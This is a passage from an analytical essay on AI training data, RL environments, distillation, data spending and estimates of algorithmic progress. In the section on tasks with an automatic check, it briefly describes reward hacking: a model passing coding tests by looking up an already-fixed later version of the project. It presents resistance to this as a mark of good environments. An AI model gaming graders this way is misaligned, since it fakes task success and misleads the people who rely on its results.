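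The raw stock could reach 3,000 trillion tokens if closed platforms and messages are included. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the extra text would delay the exhaustion date by only about a year and a half. They also doubt that developers could use much of it, because people wrote the messages without expecting a company to train on them, much of the text is poor quality, and competing companies own different parts.

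The stock of text differs for each developer. Meta has access to posts that Google does not, and OpenAI has its own users' conversations. The 2022 version of the paper estimated the text available to a single rich company at around 100 trillion words, and the text available to all major technology companies together at ten times that. Another tenfold increase would require a worldwide effort to record phone calls, messages and video meetings.

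### Pictures, video and audio

Developers can also train on pictures and video, but comparing these with text requires estimating how many text tokens they are worth. Villalobos and colleagues count one picture as 30 tokens. They chose this value from the middle of a range of estimates, from about three tokens, based on how much information a picture carries, to the hundreds that image models often use.

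Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* uses 22 tokens for each picture or second of video. The internet has about 10 trillion pictures and 10 trillion seconds of video, so this adds roughly 400 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the text in Google's index. Audio adds another 50 to 100 trillion. The paper also mentions a model that encodes each picture as 1,024 tokens. At that rate, the pictures alone would come to 10,000 trillion tokens.

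After allowing for filtering, repeated passes and growth up to 2030, Epoch AI estimates an effective stock of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. Its example for the high end starts with 2,000 trillion tokens of text and 4,000 trillion of pictures and video. Epoch AI assumes the total doubles by 2030, filters remove 80% of it, and models train on the rest ten times. Counting ten passes as ten times the text is optimistic, since even the 2023 formula values them at only about 7.8 times the original text.

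It is also uncertain how much a model learns about language from a picture. Speech is easier to use because it can be transcribed, but people say at most four or five tokens per second. Even if someone were talking the whole time, transcripts of all 10 trillion seconds of video would come to less than 50 trillion tokens, which is not much more than Qwen3's dataset.

### Translation, copyright and blocked crawlers

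Villalobos and colleagues count text in every language. A developer who wants only English text, as Penedo and colleagues did for FineWeb, can use less than half the pages in Common Crawl. Translating the rest would make them usable, but a translated page adds little if the model has already learned the same facts from an English one.

Access to the web is also shrinking. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, examined these files and the terms of service of about 14,000 websites. They found that within a year, sites holding about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used web dataset, had barred AI crawlers from all their pages. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the share was 28%. Terms of service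 restricted crawling of 45% of C4.

A crawler can ignore robots.txt, but some barriers are harder to get around. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for about a fifth of websites, started blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

These restrictions have a limited effect on the exhaustion date. If datasets grow 2.2x a year, losing 5% of the stock brings the date forward by about three weeks, and losing 45% brings it forward by about nine months. Developers may also have copies of pages they collected before a site restricted access. The effect on quality could be larger, because the sites that restrict access often have the best and most current text.

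Epoch AI thinks copyright is unlikely to greatly reduce the total amount of text available for training, because individual authors rarely have the means to sue and large publishers can sell licences, as The Atlantic and Vox Media did to OpenAI. But it expects copyright to affect books and reputable news more than the rest of the web.

### What happens when a training run reaches the limit

Progress would continue for a time after developers had used the full stock of text, because they could keep enlarging the model on the same data until the data penalty in the Chinchilla formula made up nearly all the loss left to reduce. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with a fixed dataset of 300 trillion tokens, larger models could bring as much improvement as up to 100 times more compute would with the usual balance of model size and data. Training those models would take 100 to 1,000 times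 more compute. They estimate that this would allow three to six more years of slowing progress before a plateau.

Developers would also have a strong reason to find other sources of data or learn more from the same text. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out within about two years. Yet based on a poll of their own staff, they estimated only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

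## Synthetic data, expert work and reinforcement-learning tasks

Developers who run short of human-written text can generate text with a language model, pay experts to produce examples, or use reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Token counts are a poor measure of all three.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes the quantity, quality and coverage of data, a distinction it credits to Herbie Bradley. A developer increases quantity by adding more data of a kind it already has, such as more Wikipedia articles. Higher-quality data teaches the same skills at a higher level. A developer could improve quality by adding expert solutions to hard mathematics problems or by removing bad pages from a web dataset. New data improves coverage when it adds knowledge or skills that the dataset lacks.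 Forethought's example is a step-by-step demonstration of someone building a financial model in Excel, when the existing data shows only finished models.

A token count measures quantity at best. Filtering raises quality but lowers the count, and adding data on a new area may hardly change it. For example, 5,000 demonstrations of spreadsheet work, each 10,000 tokens long, would add 50 million tokens to a dataset of 30 trillion, an increase of about 0.0002%.

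### Text written by a model

Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. A developer might give a language model a web page and ask it to rewrite the page as an encyclopaedia article or as questions and answers. The developer then filters the results and adds them to the dataset. The model can also write without a source page, for example by inventing algebra exercises.

About 30% of the tokens in NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset are synthetic, and NVIDIA counts rewritten tokens the same as original ones in the published total.

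A developer can use a language model to rewrite existing text, and only the cost of running the model limits how many tokens this produces. With 1 trillion tokens of good text and four new versions of every page, the dataset grows to 5 trillion tokens but contains roughly the same facts. Under the 2023 repetition formula, five passes over the original text are worth about 4.5 trillion fresh tokens. If a rewritten token is worth no more than a fresh one, the four new versions therefore add the equivalent of at most half a trillion fresh tokens over rereading the original. With twenty new versions, the gain could be up to about 9 trillion, because the dataset has 21 trillion tokens and 21 passes over the original are worth only about 12 trillion. Rewriting a badly written page could also make its tokens worth more than the originals.

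The variety of synthetic data matters as well as its volume. Forethought points out that today's models learned about the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that use the idea in different settings, rather than from the paper that introduced it. To teach a model a new technique with synthetic data, a developer would have to generate a similarly broad collection rather than a few papers. Forethought adds that models often learn less well from synthetic text than from human text, and that purely synthetic datasets often do worse than mixtures that include some human writing. The value of a synthetic token therefore depends partly on the rest of the dataset.

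It would help to know how much original text a developer started with, how many versions of it the model wrote, and how many of the resulting tokens remained after filtering. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gives none of these figures.

### Example answers from experts

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model to reproduce good example answers. The model learns to predict the next token, much as in pre-training, but the text demonstrates how to do a task. For example, according to Forethought, OpenAI's Project Mercury paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

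A billion web pages of average length contain about 2 trillion tokens, 40,000 times as many as in the 5,000 hypothetical spreadsheet demonstrations. The demonstrations could still do more to improve a model's ability to build a spreadsheet, because few web pages show the order in which a banker works or how she finds a mistake. Adding the two token counts together is therefore uninformative, even if the exact value of a demonstration relative to a web page is unknown.

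Counts of examples are hard to compare because an example may be a single paragraph or several days of work. Hours of work are easier to compare, though a specialist's hour may be worth far more than a non-specialist's. Forethought says that data-labelling companies such as Scale AI have moved from crowdsourced work towards credentialed experts. During such a shift, total hours could fall while the data improved.

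The number of people doing this work occasionally becomes public. *Feeding the machine* reports that Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers in early 2024. Mercor was then a young staffing company that used language models to review CVs and interview applicants. The figure roughly indicates the scale of the work, but not how long the engineers worked or how much of their output a developer used.

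Some data sold as human expert work may also be partly synthetic without the buyer knowing. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, quote a researcher who worries about contractors using language models to do the work.

### Tasks with an automatic check

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. Barber and Denain describe the usual setup, in which a task consists of a prompt and a grader, and the model acts in an environment. The grader is often a program and sometimes another language model. The environment includes the actions available to the model and whatever those actions affect, such as files or a simulated website.

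In a typical coding task, the environment is a copy of a software project in which some tests fail, and the prompt is an instruction to fix the bug. The model reads files, edits the code and runs commands, and then the grader runs the tests and scores the result. After many attempts, training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful strategies more likely.

The grader has to be hard to fool. A model can sometimes pass the tests by looking up a later version of the project, where a programmer has already fixed the bug. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to it as a key mark of quality. One researcher also complained that many website replicas are too buggy to use for training. A simple count of environments would include these.

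Even among good environments, the number of tasks per environment varies widely. A coding environment often contains one task, while a replica of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds. A developer with 1,000 software projects of one task each would have 100 times as many environments as a developer with ten simulated applications of 300 tasks each, but only a third as many tasks. The industry also uses "environment" and "task" inconsistently, so published totals from different developers may not be comparable.

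The usefulness of a task also depends on the model. Common training methods compare attempts at the same task, so a model learns nothing if all of them fail or all succeed. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks to have a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, a model has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts and about a 92% chance in 128. One interviewee said a developer might discard a task once the model solved it about 70% of the time.

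A collection of tasks changes in value as models improve, even if nobody adds or removes any. Some tasks are too hard for this year's model and will become useful next year. The model has already learned most of what it can from others. A web page can also lose value through repetition, but a task loses value because the model has learned the skill.

Counting attempts would have the same problem as counting Atari frames. A developer can run one task 64 times or 6,400 times, and each attempt produces new tokens. These tokens take compute to generate and to train on, but they don't add a new task. Developers also use successful attempts as examples for supervised training, which puts some of these tokens into the ordinary training mixture. The same work could then be counted both as a task and as tokens.

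### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, usually larger model, the teacher. The student can learn from text the teacher generates or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token.

DistilBERT, an early example, is a smaller version of Google's BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. On a chart of capability against compute, it appears to be about 33 times as efficient as BERT. But DistilBERT needed BERT as its teacher, and the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT.

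If a developer trains one student and counts all of the teacher's compute toward it, the total is 103% of BERT's compute, and the gain disappears. If k students share the teacher's compute equally, each student's total is 3% plus 100%/k of BERT's compute.

| How the teacher is counted | Compute per student, relative to BERT | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3% | 33x |
| One student | 103% | none |
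| Shared by 10 students | 13% | 7.7x |
| Shared by 1,000 students | 3.1% | 32x |

Even the 33x figure is a little high, because it compares a model with 97% of BERT's capability to BERT itself. A fairer comparison would use the compute that ordinary training needs to reach the 97% level, which is probably less than BERT used.

Running the teacher takes compute too. A model needs about 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate a token and about 6 to train on one. If a teacher with N_T active parameters writes a text and a student with N_S trains on it once, the ratio of generation compute to training compute is

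2N_T / 6N_S = N_T / 3N_S

For a teacher with 70 billion parameters and a student with 7 billion, generating the text takes about 3.3 times as much compute as training the student on it. The ratio rises if the developer throws away some of the output, and falls if the student trains on the text more than once. The formula C ≈ 6ND, applied to the student, omits the compute used to generate the text.

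In a 2026 case, GPT-6 Astra learned partly from the output of three earlier OpenAI models, which were not necessarily larger. An outsider who estimated Astra's compute from its parameters and tokens would leave out the compute used to train those models and generate the data.

The teacher model can also belong to another company. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Mint says these customers probably include laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, so the share would be about $1.7–2.3 billion. Distillation may account for only a small part of that, because customers can break the terms in other ways. A laboratory that trains on Claude's answers benefits from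 Anthropic's compute, which estimates of the laboratory's own training run don't include.

A forecaster can leave out the teacher when estimating how cheaply a small company can copy an existing capability, because the teacher already exists. The most capable models have no stronger teacher to learn from yet, so the teacher should be included when estimating how quickly they can improve. Epoch AI notes that some studies of software progress try to exclude distilled models and still find very rapid gains, so distillation is unlikely to explain all the measured progress.

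The uncounted compute may become more important as models improve. Forethought argues that developers have so far raised data quality mostly by drawing on the best human work, through better filtering or by hiring experts. To go beyond that level, a model would have to think for a long time to produce an example better than any in its training data. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, and acknowledges that the effect may be small because data in many areas is already close to the best human level. If so much thinking is needed, running models would account for more of the cost of a good dataset, and neither the token count nor the student's training compute includes the compute used to run them.

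### Spending and the price of a task

Money provides a common unit for rewritten pages, bankers' spreadsheets and simulated websites. But spending is price times quantity, so

growth in quantity = growth in spending / growth in price

If a developer's spending triples while the average price of a task rises from $500 to $2,000, it buys 25% fewer tasks than before.

Barber and Denain's interviewees said most reinforcement-learning tasks cost $200 to $2,000, with rare cases at $20,000. A simple replica of a website costs around $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a product like Slack. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five without changing the task.

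According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. The upper end looks too high. Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task, so training on 5 million tasks would cost $12 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $12 billion is roughly a full year of such spending.

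The same problem affects the revenue of data suppliers. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025) puts Surge AI's 2024 revenue at over $1 billion and Scale AI's at $870 million, and reports that Surge charged two to five times Scale's rates. A laboratory that moved $100 million of work from Scale to Surge could therefore pay $200–500 million for the same number of examples. Some of the extra might buy better quality, but the revenue figures can't show how much.

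Some customers switched data vendors. OpenAI, for example, stopped using Scale after Meta invested $14.3 billion in the company, according to TBPN Digest. A forecaster who followed only Scale's revenue would see data spending fall, and one who followed only Surge's might see it boom.

Adding suppliers' revenues together can also count the same work twice. When Scale hired engineers through Mercor, for example, their work could count towards both companies' revenue. The total also leaves out work that laboratories do in-house, and one founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories were doing substantially more of it.

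### Whether spending gives a growth rate

Surge's revenue comes closest to giving a growth rate, because figures are available for two dates. Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates annualised revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI reports over $1 billion for August 2025. But "over $1 billion" could mean that revenue had fallen slightly or doubled. Annualised revenue is also extrapolated from a short period, so in a fast-growing business it can differ a lot from the calendar-year total.

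PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports the most recent figure, a $20 billion valuation of Mercor in November. But the valuation reflects what investors expect Mercor to earn in future, including from a new business that helps other companies test and improve AI agents. Mercor has so far depended on a few laboratories, as the title of The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* indicates. As the new business grows, Mercor's revenue will become a worse measure of what laboratories spend on training data.

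The laboratories' own spending would be a better guide, but the available figures conflict. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments under contracts signed in 2025. Wing VC expected laboratory spending to grow 3–5x into 2026. Even if Anthropic's spending grew fivefold from $90 million, it would reach $450 million, less than half of the $1 billion the company reportedly discussed spending. Wing VC's estimate may cover fewer kinds of environment, and Anthropic may never spend the amount it discussed.

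By contrast, PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives an OpenAI forecast that spending on acquiring training data would fall from $500 million in one year to $200 million the next. It isn't clear which year the documents start from, or whether the forecast includes environments and work by OpenAI's own staff.

| Spending or revenue | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth |
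|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI's revenue | $1.2 billion (2024) | over $1 billion (August 2025) | unknown |
| Anthropic's environments, using Wing VC's forecast | tens of millions | 3–5 times as much | 3–5x |
| Anthropic's environments, using the reported discussions | tens of millions | over $1 billion | at least 11x |
| OpenAI's data purchases, in PC Gamer's account | $500 million | $200 million | 0.4x |

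None of these rows compares two audited figures for the same kind of spending, and three depend on forecasts or plans. These rows are not enough to estimate a growth rate for 2026, or even to establish that every large laboratory is buying more data than it did a year ago.

Spending figures suggest that data costs much less than compute. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, but Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 finances leaves only about $2.9 billion for data, salaries, marketing and everything else combined. Total expenses were about $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went to research and training compute and $2.7 billion to running models for customers.

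Compute spending is also much easier to follow over time. Anthropic's total compute costs rose 3.8x, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites the company's IPO filing. This spending figure also mixes price with quantity, but anyone can look up a chip's price and how many operations it performs.

Laboratories could make tasks more comparable by testing one fixed model on all of them. They could publish how many tasks the model solves, say, between 2% and 70% of the time, with separate totals for coding, office work and other fields. A task would count the same whether it cost $200 or $20,000, and buying exclusive rights to it wouldn't change the total. Laboratories would need to replace the fixed model every year or two as newer models surpassed it, and test both the old and new fixed models on the same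 tasks to connect the two series.

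## How algorithmic efficiency is estimated, and why the estimates spread so widely

Researchers can't measure the efficiency of a model's algorithms directly, so they infer it from how much compute the model's training took, how capable it is and when it came out. If a newer model matches an older one with less compute, they attribute the reduction to better methods, better data or both.

Epoch AI uses the term software progress for the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Many papers call this algorithmic progress, although the saving they measure usually includes the effect of better data. A single improvement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which compute would have to grow to have the same effect. If a model that used to take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train now takes 10²⁴, the gain is 3x. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all the gains since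 some starting date.

The estimates Epoch AI collected for language models range from about 1.1x to 300x a year, including their error bars. Nearly all of them come from two methods.

### Tracking the least compute for a fixed capability

The simpler method starts from a fixed level of capability. A researcher lists the models that reach it and calculates how fast the compute they needed has fallen. For two equally capable models, trained with C₁ and C₂ FLOP and released t years apart, the yearly factor is

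g = (C₁/C₂)^(1/t)

Hernandez and Brown estimated algorithmic efficiency for image recognition in 2020. They re-implemented open-source models and found that matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year (44^(1/7)). The comparison was unusually clean because they could run the models themselves and every model was trained on the same images.

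For language models, researchers mostly have to work with what others have published. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, tried the method with three reference models. They grouped models whose loss fell within a range around each reference model's loss, because two models rarely have exactly the same loss.

| Reference model | Range of loss | Compute needed halves every | Yearly factor |
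|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2.87–3.06 | 14.9 months | 1.7x |
| GPT-2 | 2.79–2.93 | 5.9 months | 4.1x |
| Gopher | 1.87–2.32 | 6.9 months | 3.3x |

The ranges for Megatron-LM and GPT-2 overlap, yet moving from one to the other more than doubles the yearly factor. Ho and colleagues didn't rely on these results for that reason. (They also describe them as a saving of 5-fold to 100-fold per year, which can't be right, since halving every 6 to 15 months is a saving of about 1.7x to 4x a year. The larger numbers look more like totals for the four years from 2019 to 2023.)

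The method is unreliable when the two models were released close together. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 performed about as well with around 5x less training compute. Putting t = 1/12 into the formula gives 5¹², an efficiency gain of about 244 million times a year. The saving may have been real, but it probably reflects differences in how the two companies trained their models rather than a month of progress across the field.

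### Adding time to a scaling law

The other method uses every model at once. Ho and colleagues took the Chinchilla formula and let both of its penalties shrink with time:

L = E + (A/N^α)·e^(−p(Y−Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(−q(Y−Y₀))

As before, L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. Y is the model's publication date in years and Y₀ is a reference date. The new constants p and q describe how fast the two penalties would shrink if N and D stayed the same.

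Multiplying the parameter penalty by e^(−p) has the same effect as multiplying N by e^(p/α), so one year of progress makes a model behave as if it had that many times more parameters. In the same way, each year makes the dataset behave as if it were e^(q/β) times larger. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows by the product of the two factors, and the time in months for the compute requirement to halve is

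T = 12 × ln 2 / (p/α + q/β)

The preprint's fitted values were α = 0.068, β = 0.040, p = 0.004 and q = 0.036. With these values, the sum in brackets is 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 and T is 8.7 months, close to the median of 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues report.

The researchers gathered more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They measured capability by how well a model predicts three standard texts, WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. These texts had been in use long enough to compare models from 2012 with models from 2023. Only about 231 models had a published loss, date, parameter count and dataset size. To stop a few papers from dominating, the researchers used at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 more.

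The formula above is one of around 90 variants they compared. To test each variant, they left out one model, fitted the formula to the others, predicted the left-out model's loss, and repeated this for every model. The variant they preferred has separate values of A and B for each test text and omits E because the data couldn't determine it. Its predictions accounted for about 91% of the variation in the left-out models' losses.

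Ho and colleagues' main estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which is an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year. At that pace, the total gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000x. They warn that this total is an extrapolation, because they never observed a gain of even 10,000x between any two models in their data.

The fit also gives imprecise estimates of p and q individually. Neither differs significantly from zero, and refits that raise one tend to lower the other. Their combined effect is better determined, which is why the halving time is still usable. Some of that effect may come from changes in how models are tested. Newer models can use more of the preceding text when they predict the next token, and a rough calculation in the paper puts the resulting yearly drop in loss at 10–60% of the drop from algorithmic progress.

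### How the stated uncertainty changed

The preprint's abstract gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The version that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues presented within a year, at the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference, gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The second interval is much wider, even though an interval that covers less probability should be narrower. The results inside the two versions show a smaller loss of confidence than these intervals suggest.

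| Version | Formulas used | Median | Interval | Interval as a yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | preferred one | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 months (95%) | 1.8x–6.3x |
| Preprint | ten best | 7.8 months | 1.5–17.6 months (95%) | 1.6x–256x |
| NeurIPS | preferred one | 6.1 months | 3.3–11.3 months (90%) | 2.1x–12x |
| NeurIPS | all those compared | 7.5 months | 1.7–22.5 months (95%) | 1.4x–133x |

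The preprint's abstract gives the interval for the preferred formula, while the NeurIPS abstract apparently gives the one for all the formulas together. The preprint already contained a wide interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, so most of the widening comes from reporting an interval that allows for the chance that the preferred formula is wrong. The preferred formula's estimate did change, from 8.4 to 6.1 months. The NeurIPS abstract also labels its interval 90%, while the body labels nearly the same interval 95%.

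Epoch AI later listed the result as 3x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 64x. This is the NeurIPS interval converted from halving times to yearly factors, so 22 months becomes 1.5x and 2 months becomes 64x. The interval looks much wider in this form because the yearly factor rises steeply as halving times get short. Cutting the halving time from eight months to seven raises the factor only from 2.8x to 3.3x, but cutting it from three months to two raises it from 16x to 64x. Ho and colleagues say there is reason to doubt the very short halving times and that they include them for transparency.

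### Estimates since 2024

WikiText can be used to compare old models with new ones, but predicting encyclopaedia text differs from what people use language models for. Reasoning and coding benchmarks are closer to actual use, but models often reach the top of one within a year or two, and it then can't distinguish good models from better ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that the score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the two, with a score of 50% when they are equal. No single benchmark had to cover all 179 models, as long as enough models had been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Capabilities Index.

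They then related capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its software. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, the models share algorithms and data and differ mainly in size, so differences between them should reflect the effect of compute alone. They then used k to calculate b for the other models and measured how fast b rose among the most capable ones. A rise of Δb in a year reduces the compute needed by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their central values were k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, which reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 6 a year.

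According to Epoch AI, the same paper also includes estimates of 10x a year from directly comparing models of equal capability and 20x from an ordinary regression. Epoch AI lists two other estimates from 2025. Aaron Scher tracked the least compute needed to reach fixed capability levels and got a median of 16x a year, though his overall guess was 20x. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker fitted a statistical model and got 3x.

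In 2026 Anson Ho, a lead author of both the 2024 study and *A Rosetta Stone*, wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that his best guess for software progress was around 10x a year, counting all training compute, including post-training. He added that his guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Method | Saving per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, preprint | scaling law with time | 2.8x | 1.8x–5.3x (95%) |
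| Ho and colleagues, NeurIPS | scaling law with time | 2.8x | 1.5x–64x (90%) |
| Scher | fixed capability | 16x median, 20x overall guess | 2x–200x (80%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | slope from Llama models | 6x | 1x–50x across model families |
| the same | fixed capability | 10x | 2x–400x |
| the same | ordinary regression | 20x | 7x–40x (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | statistical model | 3x | 2x–40x (95%) |
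| Ho's 2026 guess | judgement | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |

The last column mixes several kinds of uncertainty, so a narrower range isn't necessarily a better estimate. The rows also share authors, data and methods, so their rough agreement on "several times a year" is weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent results would be.

Ho still thinks the agreement is meaningful, and he also compares two OpenAI models. gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier but scores much higher on the MMLU exam. He uses the relation between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given score fell 2–5x a year. This check is useful because it needs so little statistics, though it depends on one exam and one company.

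### Why the same trend can give 3x or 20x

Much of the spread in *A Rosetta Stone* comes from the number k. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, partly because of compute and partly because of software. Under their formula, that rise requires effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(0.55/k) a year. Dividing this factor by the 5x annual growth in actual training compute gives the part due to software.

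| Source of k | k | Growth in effective compute | Left for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 16x | 3.1x |
| Average of three generations | 0.168 | 26x | 5.3x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 98x | 20x |

This shortcut nearly matches the paper's full calculation, which gives 4x for Llama 2, 6x for the average and 20x for Llama 3.1. A modest disagreement about how much compute helps therefore becomes a sixfold disagreement about software. If k is low, compute contributed little to the improvement, so most of it is attributed to software.

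This calculation used only four models from each generation of Llama. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the low value from Llama 3.1 but saw no strong reason to exclude it. A larger sample would help, but few developers publish the training compute of several models made with the same methods and data. Developers often publish no compute figures for the most capable closed models, and estimating compute from benchmark scores would be circular here.

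Even with better benchmarks, a developer can deliberately train a model to do well on particular tests without improving it as much at other work, and the result looks like a saving in compute. Ho expects this to make the estimates only slightly too high, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

### Laboratories with unequal software

The formula in the 2024 study assumes that software improves only with publication date, so two models published on the same day get the same software quality, whichever laboratory made them. Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption can bias the result badly.

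Suppose one laboratory trains a model with 10 times as much compute as its rival and software that is 3 times as efficient, so its effective compute is 30 times as large. If researchers use a formula that assumes equal software, they attribute the whole difference between the models to the 10x in compute and overestimate how much compute helps. When they apply the formula to the historical trend, they then attribute too little of the improvement to software. If laboratories with few chips instead compensate with better software, researchers underestimate how much compute helps and overestimate software progress.

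Epoch AI reports a calculation by Whitfill that algorithmic efficiency could be growing up to 9 times more slowly than Ho's paper estimated. If that means the compute needed for a given level of performance takes nine times as long to halve, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months, and the compute needed would fall by a factor of only about 1.1 a year. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating.

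The Llama comparison in *A Rosetta Stone* avoids part of this problem because it estimates k from models that one company made in the same way. But this leaves only four models, and the table above shows how unstable the estimate is with so little data. Using hundreds of models reduces the noise but risks the bias.

### Compute spent after pre-training

The 2024 study covers only pre-training. Estimates based on benchmarks also include some of the benefit of post-training, because developers usually publish scores for the finished model. But there is little public information about how much compute post-training took. If an estimate leaves that compute out, the gains from it are counted as software progress.

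The size of this error depends on the time between the models. Suppose an older model had no post-training and a newer one used as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. Counting only pre-training makes the newer model look twice as efficient as it is. If the models are a year apart, a true efficiency gain of 3x per year would appear as 6x. If they are five years apart, the error raises the yearly gain by only about 15%, from 3x to 3.4x. Estimates that concentrate on the last year or two, when reasoning models spread, are therefore the most prone to this error.

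The few separate estimates for post-training don't form a trend. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most individual techniques were worth between 5x and 30x in compute. Ho and Berg put the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10x on science and mathematics tests. Neither is a yearly rate. Anthropic has given a yearly rate of 3x, but Epoch AI notes that this estimate is informal and was published without any reasoning.

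### Advantages that grow with compute

All the formulas so far assume that an improvement saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training their own models.

One study started with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern parts with older ones to measure how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most parts made little difference. A newer activation function, a simple operation inside the network, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding each token's position in the text reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps saved less than 5%. The two largest gains, each a factor of 1.87, came from moving a step that keeps the numbers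 inside the network in a stable range and from using a better optimiser.

The savings also didn't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four modern parts at once, the older design needed 1.33 times as much compute, far less than the 3.43 times predicted by multiplying the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. With their own tests and the results they could find in other papers, they could explain a total gain of less than 100x, a small part of the 22,000x from the 2024 study.

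They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the network design it replaced, over a range of sizes. To match the transformer's loss at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute. To match its loss at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the LSTM needed 26 times as much, so the transformer's advantage grew about fourfold as its compute grew about thirtyfold.

The reason is that the two designs improve at different speeds as compute (C) grows. Gundlach and colleagues fitted each with a curve in which the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−α), and found α = 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives an advantage that grows as

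C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. If the largest training runs grow 5x a year, the measured gain grows by about 1.9x a year even if nobody invents a better algorithm.

Switching from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance between parameters and tokens also saves more compute in larger runs. Ho and colleagues calculated a saving of 1.75x at the scale of GPT-2 and 4x at the scale of Google's PaLM. Gundlach and colleagues estimate nearly 10x at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they use as the 2025 frontier. At that scale, they attribute 91% of the total efficiency gain since the LSTM, measured on a log scale, to this change and the switch to transformers combined.

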